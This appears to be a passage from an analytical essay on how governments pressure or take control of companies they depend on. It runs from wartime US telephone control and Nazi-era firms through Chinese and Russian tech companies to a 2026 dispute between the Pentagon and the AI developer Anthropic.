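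### Telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919

AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was in much better condition than the railroads and had campaigned against nationalization since 1913. Its opponent, Postmaster General Albert Burleson, thought the Post Office should run the wires as it ran the mail. By 1913 every other major country already had a publicly owned telephone system, and Britain had cut rates right after taking over its own.

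The war gave Burleson better arguments for a takeover. He warned that spies could use the network, and telegraph workers were threatening to strike because Western Union would not accept a union. Western Union's president opposed a takeover but said publicly that he preferred one to giving in to the union. Wilson assured Congress that he would use the power only if there was a strike, and the House voted for it 222 to 4. Wilson signed the resolution on July 16, 1918, and ordered the takeover six days later, although the union had called off its strike. Burleson took control of the undersea cables on November 18, a week after the armistice, which led critics to accuse him of wanting permanent government ownership.

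Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, told two colleagues that he had never "felt so helpless", but government control soon proved less threatening than he had feared. The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson left the company's managers in place and later put a board of industry executives in charge of operations. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes and accepted the risk of losses. Burleson also approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies and introduced an installation charge that AT&T had wanted for years.

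AT&T's market share had fallen below half by 1907 but recovered to 80% by 1934. Janson and Yoo attribute part of that recovery to Burleson's mergers. Officials legally controlled the company but depended on its executives for advice and adopted much of what the executives wanted. This comes close to "state capture" in the usual sense, in which a firm steers the government.

Burleson raised long-distance rates by 20% and then raised local rates. Ten states won injunctions against some of the local increases, but the Supreme Court then ruled eight to one that Congress's war power overrode state control. The telephone system still lost money. The government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company waived $4 million.

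By June 1919 Burleson had almost no allies. Customers had expected lower rates, and state regulators had lost their power to set rates. Unions had found that the government treated a strike against it as illegitimate, and they wanted to bargain with a private employer again. AT&T and the smaller telephone companies asked for their property back. Representative James Aswell, who had sponsored the takeover, said he owed Congress an apology if government control meant higher rates. John and Laborie add that wartime work with the Army Signal Corps had improved the reputation of private telephone management.

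The network also constantly needed new capital. An AT&T vice president testified that each new telephone required an investment of about $150 and that the company had installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919, a total of about $25 million. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments have difficulty overseeing industries with fast-changing technology and heavy investment. AI fits that description at least as well as the telephone did in 1919.

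The resolution had limited the takeover to the war, so Burleson would have needed a new law to keep the wires. Congress instead returned them at midnight on July 31, 1919, and let his rate increases stand for up to four months. Government control of radio ended differently, with the creation of RCA.

### Junkers, IG Farben and Krupp

In the United States, voters, an expiring law and a hostile Congress helped end federal control. German companies had no such protection after the Nazis took power in 1933.

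Hugo Junkers owned an aircraft company and an engine company in Dessau. His metal planes included the Ju 52, which airlines flew on several continents. But he was short of cash. Time's *Aeronautics* described the aircraft company as on the verge of receivership and in long negotiations for government aid, although on paper its assets exceeded its debts.

The Nazi regime wanted Hugo Junkers to help with rearmament. According to Grace's Guide's *Hugo Junkers*, he declined, and officials demanded his patents and shares, threatening to imprison him for high treason. He gave up majority stakes in both companies in 1933, and the regime then barred him from Dessau. The Landesarchiv Sachsen-Anhalt, a regional archive, holds a file on his surveillance from 1933 to 1935, *Überwachung von Professor Hugo Junkers*. He died on his 76th birthday, in February 1935, while negotiating over his remaining shares.

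The air ministry wanted planes in large numbers, and a nearly insolvent company that spent heavily on research was poorly placed to supply them. Hermann Göring, the new aviation minister, may also have had a personal motive. The Local's *The German who built planes out of metal* (2015) reports that Junkers had once refused him a job as a test pilot. The regime lost little by removing Junkers, because the factories and most of the engineers stayed, and the company went on to build the Ju 87 and Ju 88 bombers.

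IG Farben, a chemical company, was harder to replace. It knew how to make gasoline from coal and rubber from chemicals, and a country preparing to fight a war under blockade needed both. In December 1933 the regime began by guaranteeing IG Farben a price for synthetic gasoline that would cover its costs and a profit, if the company expanded production.

Krupp, the steel and arms maker, fits the selection rule less well. Its head, Gustav Krupp, kept his distance from Hitler before 1933 but then organized industry's donations to the Nazi party. The company's main conflict with the regime, shared with the rest of heavy industry, came in 1937, when Göring took iron ore fields from the steel companies for a new state firm, the Hermann-Göring-Werke. The company still prospered from rearmament, and in 1943 Hitler decreed that the family could pass it to a single heir without paying inheritance tax.

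Both companies used forced laborers and concentration camp prisoners. IG Farben built a rubber plant at Auschwitz, and thousands of the prisoners who worked on it died.

### How free German companies were

Historians disagree about how far companies like IG Farben chose what they did. *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner, 2006) argues that private property meant more under the Nazis than people often assume. Despite rationing and licenses, companies had "ample scope" to plan their own production and investment. The state usually respected freedom of contract, even for war-related projects, and offered companies several kinds of contract. For example, a company could build a plant itself with a price guarantee, or run one that the state had paid for. One reason for this restraint was that officials believed private owners would produce more efficiently.

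In his 2008 lecture *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, the historian Peter Hayes calls these claims half-truths. He agrees that the regime preferred rewards to force, but thinks a few spectacular uses of force made the rewards work. The regime took Junkers's companies in 1933 and made private firms pay for a new synthetic fuel company, Brabag, in 1934. When the steel companies resisted the loss of their ore fields in 1937, Göring threatened their leaders with prosecution for economic sabotage, and the resistance collapsed. By 1941, when the regime set up a company to exploit oil in conquered eastern Europe, the firms it invited simply paid their share.

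Buchheim answers that executives didn't take threats of nationalization seriously, because carrying them out would have done the regime more harm than good. Hayes has good evidence against this. In October 1938 Göring demanded that industry raise its export earnings by a billion marks, and warned that he would otherwise appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole sectors. Leading steel and coal executives met to discuss the demand. According to a memorandum of the meeting, apparently by the chairman of the largest steel company, "an expropriation will not be avoidable" if the state finds their performance unsatisfactory. The following year the regime did appoint a commissioner for coal.

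According to Hayes, the executives usually feared nationalization less than losing markets or technical knowledge to a more cooperative rival. When IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibers, the regime helped set up five regional competitors. In 1940 the company's executives argued for joining a plan to make aluminum in occupied Norway, partly because the Hermann-Göring-Werke might do it if they refused. The prospect of a substitute was therefore a means of coercion in Germany, whereas the earlier calculation treated a substitute as an alternative to coercion.

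Hayes also looks at projects that companies wanted and the state blocked, which are a better test of their freedom than the contracts they signed. In early 1939 the chemical company Degussa asked to build plants for metallic sodium and hydrogen peroxide, two of its main products. It had money in reserve, but Johannes Eckell, the official in charge of chemicals, refused the permits and materials until 1942. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben, Eckell's former employer.

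The regime also gained influence inside companies. In 1938 and 1939 the chairmen of IG Farben and Degussa tried to cut spending on new plants because their reserves were running out. They failed because several of their own division heads preferred to keep expanding with government support. An AI company could split in a similar way if its defense division came to depend on a ministry whose terms the rest of the company wanted to refuse.

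Hayes has the stronger case on large companies, because a contract signed to avoid a threat can look exactly like one signed freely. He concedes that Buchheim and Scherner's account may fit smaller firms better. They replied to him in *Corporate freedom of action in Nazi Germany* (2009). Neither side thinks conviction led companies to do whatever the regime wanted. *Corporations and the Nazi regime* (2021) quotes Hayes's judgment that very few studies still find that business leaders generally accepted Nazi economic policy.

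Fear does not excuse what the companies did, because the regime rarely forced them to use concentration camp prisoners and many companies asked for them. According to the Jewish Book Council's review of Hayes's latest book, *Profits and Persecution* (2025), Hayes concludes that big business never raised any material objection to Hitler's plans.

### How the cases come out

| Company | Main conflict with the state | What made it vulnerable | Outcome |
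|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1773–1858 | Who should govern India, and at whose expense | Debt and an expiring charter | Directed while still private from 1784, absorbed in 1858 |
| US railroads, 1917–20 | Rates | Poor finances and congestion | Directed while still private, then returned |
| AT&T and Western Union, 1918–19 | Public ownership and unions | Emergency war powers | Directed while still private, then returned |
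| Junkers, 1933–35 | Rearmament | Shortage of cash and threat of prison | Absorbed |
| IG Farben, 1933–45 | How fast to expand, and where | State-backed rivals and control of materials | Directed while still private |
| Krupp, 1933–45 | Iron ore | Dependence on arms orders | Willing partner |

No company in the table stayed independent throughout its conflict with the state, but six cases can't establish how often companies lose their independence. All six are in the table because their conflicts left a record, and historians would have had much less to write about if a government had quietly accepted a company's refusal. The steel companies in the 1952 seizure won in court, so including them would add a case that ended with the companies independent.

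Some of the codes are also debatable. Buchheim and Scherner's findings would support coding IG Farben as a willing partner. The railroads could have the same code because they welcomed federal control, and AT&T nearly qualifies because it benefited so much.

Every case involved war or preparation for war, except the middle decades of the East India Company's decline. Both make a company's product more valuable to the state and make it politically easier for the state to take control. One congressman said in 1918 that nobody in the House would refuse Wilson a power he needed to conduct the war. The table therefore provides little evidence of what a government would do to an indispensable company in peacetime.

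The cases support the claim that governments try to control companies they depend on. They also support Shleifer and Vishny's point that a state can direct a firm without owning it. Ministers ran Indian policy through a private company for 74 years, and the Nazi regime left IG Farben in its shareholders' hands.

These cases give less support to the idea that being indispensable exposes a company to state control. The East India Company, the railroads and Junkers were all short of money when the state moved against them, and a company that needs a rescue is easy to control whether or not anyone could replace it. AT&T is the clearest case of a healthy company losing control, and it regained control within a year. Both American takeovers were temporary, ending because Congress had put a time limit on them and because federal control had become unpopular with voters.

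Most of these companies fought with their governments over money, territory or who would be in charge. Only Junkers is known to have refused on policy grounds to supply what the state wanted, so his case comes closest to a company checking a government by refusal. He lost his companies within months, and the regime got its bombers from the factories he had built.

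## Leading technology companies in China and Russia

Large technology companies in China and Russia have little more legal protection than Hugo Junkers, who had no court that would give him back his factories. These companies can sue government agencies and occasionally win, but judges rarely stop a policy that the national leadership wants. Even so, both governments have mostly left them in private hands, and have several times settled for less control than they could have taken.

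### Ant Group and Alibaba

Jack Ma founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users. Ant also matched borrowers with banks for a fee. By mid-2020 it had arranged outstanding loans of about 2.1 trillion yuan (over $300 billion) but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so the banks would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers stopped paying.

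On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Ant Group, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On November 2 regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, a record at the time.

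The regulators had a good case, because Ant earned fees on loans while others bore the risks. But the securities regulator had cleared the sale less than two weeks earlier, when Ant's business was the same, so Ma's speech probably affected the timing. The exchange's notice cited changes in regulation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the sale.

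In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants sell only on its platform. Merchants had complained about this for years. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019, and the law allowed up to 10%. Alibaba did not appeal, and said in an open letter that it was "full of gratitude and respect". Two days later Ant agreed to restructure itself as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, reducing his share of the votes from over 50% to about 6%. Alipay kept working throughout, and the state didn't take a majority of either company.

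State investors bought very small stakes in several technology groups. In April 2021, a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. A state fund took a similar stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries in 2023. These Chinese stakes are mostly in subsidiaries that publish news and video, whereas the US government's golden share in US Steel lets it veto decisions such as plant closures. Business records show the shares and the directors' names, but outsiders can't see what the directors block.

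### The cost of the campaign, and the reconciliation

Alibaba was worth about $860 billion in late October 2020 and less than $200 billion two years later. When Ant offered to buy back some of its shares in July 2023, it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than before its halted share sale. By then, press estimates put the combined loss in market value of China's largest internet companies at over $1 trillion.

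The campaign caused only part of Alibaba's fall, because China's pandemic lockdowns, new competitors and an American threat to delist Chinese companies also hurt the company. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by American technology companies, ended those two years roughly where it began, so a worldwide slump in technology shares can't explain the fall.

The effect on new investment is even harder to measure. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that IT Juzi, a Chinese database, listed 51,302 startups founded in 2018 and only 1,202 founded in 2023. Such databases often add a company only after it raises money, so they undercount recent startups. The comparison also starts two years before regulators stopped Ant's share sale.

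The government evidently thought the campaign had gone far enough. From 2023, officials said it was largely complete and praised the same companies for creating jobs. In February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with an unexpectedly cheap and capable AI model, Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, with Ma in the front row. A week later, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years. The government also passed a law that year promising private companies fairer treatment, but Ma did not regain control of Ant.

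### Published rules for AI developers

The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach to AI companies "state steering". It argues that a government takeover of these companies could drive away researchers and slow the work. It also argues that the government rarely needs to take them over, because it can already influence them through data rules, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

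Moving to Singapore did not put Manus, a startup whose AI agent carries out tasks for its users, out of Beijing's reach. 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes how Manus moved its headquarters and core staff there from China in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

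On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the existing list, notes that the list bans exports of some technologies and requires approval for the rest, but doesn't describe how officials decide. The new draft would ban exports of large models trained on the most sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defense or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

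Other models would need a license if they meet any of several conditions, which 荣 says include training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, having at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranking among the world's ten best. The last condition ties control to success, since a developer could become subject to the rules by overtaking a foreign rival.

The draft also has broad exceptions. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson says that companies may still offer restricted models to foreigners through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A company would need a license to install such a model on a foreign customer's own computers, but would automatically get one to run it on its own cloud abroad. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source releases would get licenses automatically.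 The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand. These exceptions protect the ways Chinese developers win most of their foreign users.

The public consultation closed on November 15, but one part of the policy was binding from the first day. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreigner take control of the technology's owner. The ministry would therefore learn of another deal like the sale of Manus before the deal closed. The June export directive to Anthropic had a similar aim, but it cut off foreign users immediately, which the Chinese draft does not do.

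The government has also published rules that let it stop people from leaving the country. 新华网's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) gives the text, which took effect on September 15. Officials may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on technology exports in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. The same article of the rules limits exit bans for certain other offenses to three years but sets no limit for this one. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they need not do so if that could affect national security, and a person who doesn't know the reasons will find it hard to appeal.

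In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), political scientist Chong Ja Ian says that officials can define the offenses vaguely and that outsiders will learn how they use the power only from actual cases. Dylan Loh, another Singapore academic, thinks the rules also signal that China will act against leaks.

### Controls known from press reports

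The published travel rules apply to people who have broken export rules, but journalists describe limits on people who have broken none. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before traveling abroad. In September it added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays Bloomberg's caution that this is not a blanket ban and that nobody knows whether it covers every family. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and no public document sets out such a system.

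If the reports are right, the policy addresses the main obstacle to taking control of an AI company. Keeping key staff in the country raises d, the share of a firm's value that survives coercion, at least for a while, although an engineer who can't leave can still work slowly. The government has reason to worry, because a few people who know a company's methods can take them to a foreign rival. But the restriction also makes it riskier for specialists to become important, and InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's warning that ambitious ones may emigrate early in their careers, before they matter enough to need permission.

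Guidance on chips is also mostly unpublished. In July 2025, China's internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in a chip it sold in China. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had also told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. According to Reuters, officials then ordered data centers with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Beijing wants to depend less on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and Chinese chipmakers need customers in order to improve.

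Officials seem to have allowed DeepSeek an exception. They reportedly encouraged it to train a new model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. If officials had insisted on Huawei's chips for training, they would have delayed the best-known AI model in the country.

State investment is easier to document because companies announce it. In March 2025, the AI developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) raised over a billion yuan from investors that included funds backed by the city of Hangzhou, and then 500 million yuan from a state company in Zhuhai. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan had started that January. These investments give local governments a reason to help a company grow, but the announcements contain little information about what influence investors gain.

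Officials had also considered a much stricter export policy. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that they had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. The October draft allows that access. The companies may have persuaded officials to allow it, though officials could still restrict it in some other way.

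### VKontakte

Pavel Durov founded VKontakte in 2006. During protests against election fraud in December 2011, the Federal Security Service (FSB) asked him to close opposition groups on the site. He refused and posted a picture of a dog in a hoodie with its tongue out.

Durov's control was weaker than it looked. He owned only about 12% of VKontakte and ran it partly because Mail.ru, an internet group controlled by the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, let him vote its 40%. In April 2013 police searched the company's offices over an incident in which a driver had allegedly hit a policeman. That week Durov's cofounders sold their combined 48% to United Capital Partners, an investment fund he considered close to the Kremlin.

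In December 2013 the FSB demanded that VKontakte hand over personal data on the organizers of groups that supported the protests in Kyiv. Pavel Durov, the company's founder, later published the demand and said he had refused because handing over Ukrainians' data would be illegal and a betrayal. In January 2014 he sold his shares to an associate of Alisher Usmanov. In March he refused a demand from prosecutors to close a group run by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and in April the company dismissed him. It said he had never properly withdrawn a resignation letter that he had called an April Fool's joke. He left Russia, and by September Mail.ru owned the whole company.

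The state never formally took anything from Pavel Durov, VKontakte's founder. United Capital Partners, a shareholder, complained that he was using VKontakte's resources to build his messaging app, Telegram, and its managers denied acting for the Kremlin. But the shareholders who removed him had other businesses that depended on the government's goodwill, and he had refused the FSB and then, within four months, the prosecutors on sensitive matters. In 2021, companies linked to the state gas producer Gazprom took control of VKontakte's parent.

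The government lost little by removing Durov, because VKontakte's users stayed, along with their messages and photographs. The company later developed Max, a messaging app that manufacturers have had to install on phones sold in Russia since September 2025. Telegram, which Durov took with him, was harder to control. Russia tried to block it in 2018 and gave up two years later, partly because Russian officials used the app themselves. In 2025, however, the government restricted calls on Telegram.

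### Yandex

Yandex, which ran Russia's leading search engine, gave the state more influence in stages. In 2009 it had a Dutch parent company and was preparing to sell shares in New York. That year it sold a golden share to the state-controlled bank Sberbank for one euro. The share let Sberbank veto the sale of more than a quarter of Yandex.

In 2019 a member of parliament proposed a bill to limit foreign ownership of "significant" internet companies to 20%, and Yandex's shares fell sharply. The company negotiated, and that November it announced a new foundation, with representatives of universities and business groups, to hold the golden share. The foundation could block anyone from acquiring 10% of Yandex, veto transactions involving Russian users' data, and nominate two of the twelve directors. The sponsor then withdrew the bill. The state had obtained a veto over what worried it most,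 and Yandex kept its foreign investors and most of its freedom to run the business.

Yandex had less freedom over news. A law in force since 2017 made large news aggregators liable for false stories unless the stories came from registered media, so Yandex's front page mostly showed outlets that the state tolerated. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, millions of readers saw the government's account of the war on that page. Yandex sold its news service to VKontakte's parent company that year.

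The war also ended the compromise over ownership. Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares, thousands of employees left Russia, and the European Union sanctioned the company's founder, Arkady Volozh, who later condemned the invasion as barbaric. In February 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent agreed to sell its Russian business to a group of managers and Russian investors for 475 billion rubles, then about $5.2 billion. The whole company had been worth about $30 billion in late 2021. Russia required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell at a discount of at least 50%. The deal, which also needed official approval, closed that July.

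The Russian government had a reason to object to foreign ownership of Yandex, which held records of the searches, taxi trips and emails of much of the population while its parent was subject to Dutch law. But sanctions and the collapse of foreign investment also pushed the parent to sell. Russia kept the search engine but lost many of the people who could have built its next large business. The Dutch company kept about 1,300 employees and a data center in Finland, renamed itself Nebius, and in 2025 signed a contract worth at least $17 billion to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI.

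### Whether dominance invited the intervention

On one reading, these governments intervened because the companies had become too important to leave alone. Ant handled payments for most Chinese adults. Russia's 2019 bill covered only "significant" companies, and China's draft export list singles out the world's ten best models. The first condition that the Cairo Review says might lead Beijing to consider harsher measures is an indispensable lab resisting the state's guidance, especially on military or security uses.

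A competing explanation is that both governments do this to any company that gets in their way, and that the world notices only the famous ones. In July 2021 China barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit. There were thousands of these companies and none was indispensable, yet the largest lost around 90% of their market value within months. Manus also had plenty of competitors. Russia's surveillance laws require both small and large messaging services to store users' messages for the FSB. Ant had been dominant for years before regulators stopped its share sale, ten days after Ma's speech.

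The rival reading better explains why the governments intervened, since neither seems to have needed a company to be dominant first. But dominance helps explain how they intervened. China largely abolished for-profit tutoring but kept Alipay running, and Russia dropped its ownership bill once Yandex offered a less damaging alternative. The Chinese comparison is imperfect, because Beijing wanted less tutoring but didn't want fewer payments. VKontakte doesn't fit the pattern either, since its popularity won Durov no leniency. The government could replace him without losing the product, because users could stay without him.

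Yandex came closest to successfully refusing a government demand. In June 2019 the Russian news outlet RBC reported that the FSB had demanded the encryption keys to Yandex's email and file storage, and that the company had not handed them over. A deputy prime minister promised to protect the company's business. Within days officials said the two sides had reached an agreement, but they did not say what Yandex had given the FSB instead.

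## What has let indispensable companies hold out

In 2019 the Russian state could have forced Yandex to hand over its encryption keys, but it negotiated. A government may hold back because it needs the company's product right away, because the staff might leave, or because the company can survive on its other customers. A company may also find it easier to hold out if nobody can buy out its owners, or if the law protects it and officials have to respect that law.

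### SpaceX in June 2025

On June 5, 2025, President Trump and Elon Musk, who had left his post as a White House adviser the week before, quarreled publicly over a budget bill. Trump suggested canceling government contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. Musk answered that his rocket company, SpaceX, would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat that evening.

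Each man's threat, if carried out, would also have hurt his own side. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) wrote to the acting national security adviser that Dragon was the only American craft that could take astronauts to the station and back, under a NASA contract worth about $5 billion. The Pentagon had awarded SpaceX $7.6 billion since 2003 and relied on it to launch spy satellites. Boeing's rival capsule had flown home empty in 2024 after its thrusters failed, and its two test pilots had to return on a Dragon.

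On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. According to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), the scorecards had to list each contract's value and whether a competitor could do the work. In effect, officials were estimating s, the share of SpaceX's value that a substitute could supply. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that they concluded most of the contracts were too important to cut. According to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*, a White House official said the review covered other companies too, but Reuters' sources described it as preparation for possible retaliation against Musk.

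This is good evidence that a government's dependence on a company can protect the company from exclusion. It is weaker evidence that a company can check a government by refusing, because SpaceX had not refused to do anything the government wanted. Musk's only threat to withhold a service lasted a few hours, and SpaceX would have lost one of its best customers if he had carried it out.

The quarrel also led some people to call for nationalizing SpaceX or seizing it under the Defense Production Act. Warren pointed to a less drastic option, a law that lets the government use a company's patented inventions without a license, though the company can then sue for compensation. She first asked the administration which other companies could do SpaceX's work. Pentagon officials were already considering a smaller role for SpaceX in Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system. But replacing a rocket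 company takes years, and the government had no other way to fly its astronauts in the meantime.

### Agencies that wanted Mythos

AI models are much easier to replace than rockets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, says he recognized the military's dependence on Claude after the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a software contractor, whether the raid had used Claude. Michael then wondered what would happen if a safeguard stopped the software during the next operation. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Claude had until recently been the only model authorized for classified work. Michael wanted every leading developer on the same terms, "because I need redundancy". Any military planner would want that redundancy, whatever they thought of Anthropic's limits.

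*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks. The change took about four months. Installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains, but retraining people who have learned to work with the old one takes longer. The Pentagon had allowed for this in March with a memo that made exemptions beyond the six-month phase-out possible, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

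Anthropic then regained some of its leverage by building something its rivals did not yet have. In April it gave about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it generally. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that one of them was the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. On April 17 Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to discuss the government's use of Mythos. Sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon.

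Civilian agencies kept buying Claude after a court order in March blocked the government-wide ban. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Because the ban was already blocked, these purchases don't show that demand changed anyone's policy. Demand helped Anthropic more clearly in court, where Judge Lin cited the government's use of Mythos as a sign that its security concerns were not sincere.

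The Pentagon did not soften its position. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that on July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by September 1, almost a month before the department's own deadline. The NSA's needs did not prevent the June export order either. While the order was in force, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits.

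Relations with the rest of the administration had improved by September. Lutnick, who had signed the June order, said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). That week Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had helped repair the relationship, publicly praised a Trump post supporting data centers. A day after Brown and Lutnick appeared together, Michael responded by posting that the company was still a designated supply chain risk.

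Officials who wanted Mythos were allies for Anthropic inside the government, and they probably made a complete ban harder to sustain. But they did not support the company's right to restrict the model. Lutnick said relations improved because Anthropic had done what the government asked.

### Know-how that can walk out

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power employees can have. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Altman was back in less than a week. Besides loyalty, many employees had a financial motive, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

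The threat worked because the directors would have been left running an almost empty company. jhallard gives reasons to think a government would face the same problem. jhallard estimates that a researcher in the top 1% might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile, and many of the best are already rich enough to quit on principle. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Hiring stars isn't enough to rebuild a team. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not caught up with the leading labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

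OpenAI's employees could all have moved to Microsoft, which had the computers and the legal rights to continue their work. Staff who left a coerced lab would probably scatter, and many would join rivals that already sell to the government, improving the substitutes available to it. If the next-best model supplies 30% of what the government wants from Anthropic, and an influx of Anthropic's researchers raises this to 60%, Anthropic's refusal would deprive the government of 40% of what it wants rather than 70%. The staff would have protected the company from seizure but made its refusal matter less.

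A government can also make leaving harder. Many researchers at American labs hold temporary visas, and jhallard expects officials could speed up renewals for companies that cooperate and slow them for others. Officials could also require security clearances for some kinds of AI work and grant exceptions to labs they favor. These measures would hurt the country's own research if the people affected went home.

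Researchers who leave can't take the chips, data centers or trained models with them. How much these are worth to the government depends on how long it needs them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a seized model supplies 0.9 of the value of full cooperation in the first month, and that this falls by 0.1 each month as rivals release better models. The average is 0.8 over three months and 0.55 over eight. With the earlier costs and a substitute worth 0.3, the government gains from coercion if the firm keeps more than about 0.59 of its value. It would therefore do better to seize the model for a three-month emergency, but not for an eight-month program that it valued equally.

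The balance of power between a government and a lab's staff is shifting because AI models now write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. jhallard mentions reports that engineers at xAI used Claude to write software until Anthropic cut off their access, which suggests that even a rival lab found its own models a poor replacement. A government that seized a lab today would get both its work and the models that do much of that work. It would still need people to choose experiments and notice when a result is wrong, but nobody knows how many. The threat to resign will protect a company less each year if that number keeps falling, though if the last 50 researchers turn out to be irreplaceable, they could have more leverage than the thousands of others ever had.

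### Other customers and other places

A company that sells mostly to private customers can afford to lose the government as a customer. In February 2026 Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $14 billion, while its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of that.

Hegseth's attempted boycott was a way around this, because it would have made defense contractors choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, were also defense contractors. Rozenshtein called the ban on commercial activity "flatly illegal", but the threat could still frighten customers. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, told FedScoop in September that companies might avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next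 target.

Other governments within the same country can also be customers. On March 30, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order for the state to review federal supply chain labels itself, according to Particle.news' *Newsom Orders California to Set Its Own AI Rules for State Contracts*. In June he announced an agreement that offers Claude to every state agency, and to cities and counties, at half the usual price per user. The deal includes free training and technical help from Anthropic's developers, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). Agencies already used Claude to shorten waits at the motor vehicle department, help administer health insurance for low-income people and find flaws in the state's software.

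Newsom's June 29 announcement of California's agreement with Anthropic did not include a dollar value, and a half-price sale with free training may not earn the company much. Part of the agreement's value is political, since officials in the largest state now have a reason to object if Washington disrupts the service. But the federal order had already kept Fable 5 off the market for 17 days when Newsom announced the deal. California's support could not bring it back, because a state can decide what its own employees use but has no power over exports.

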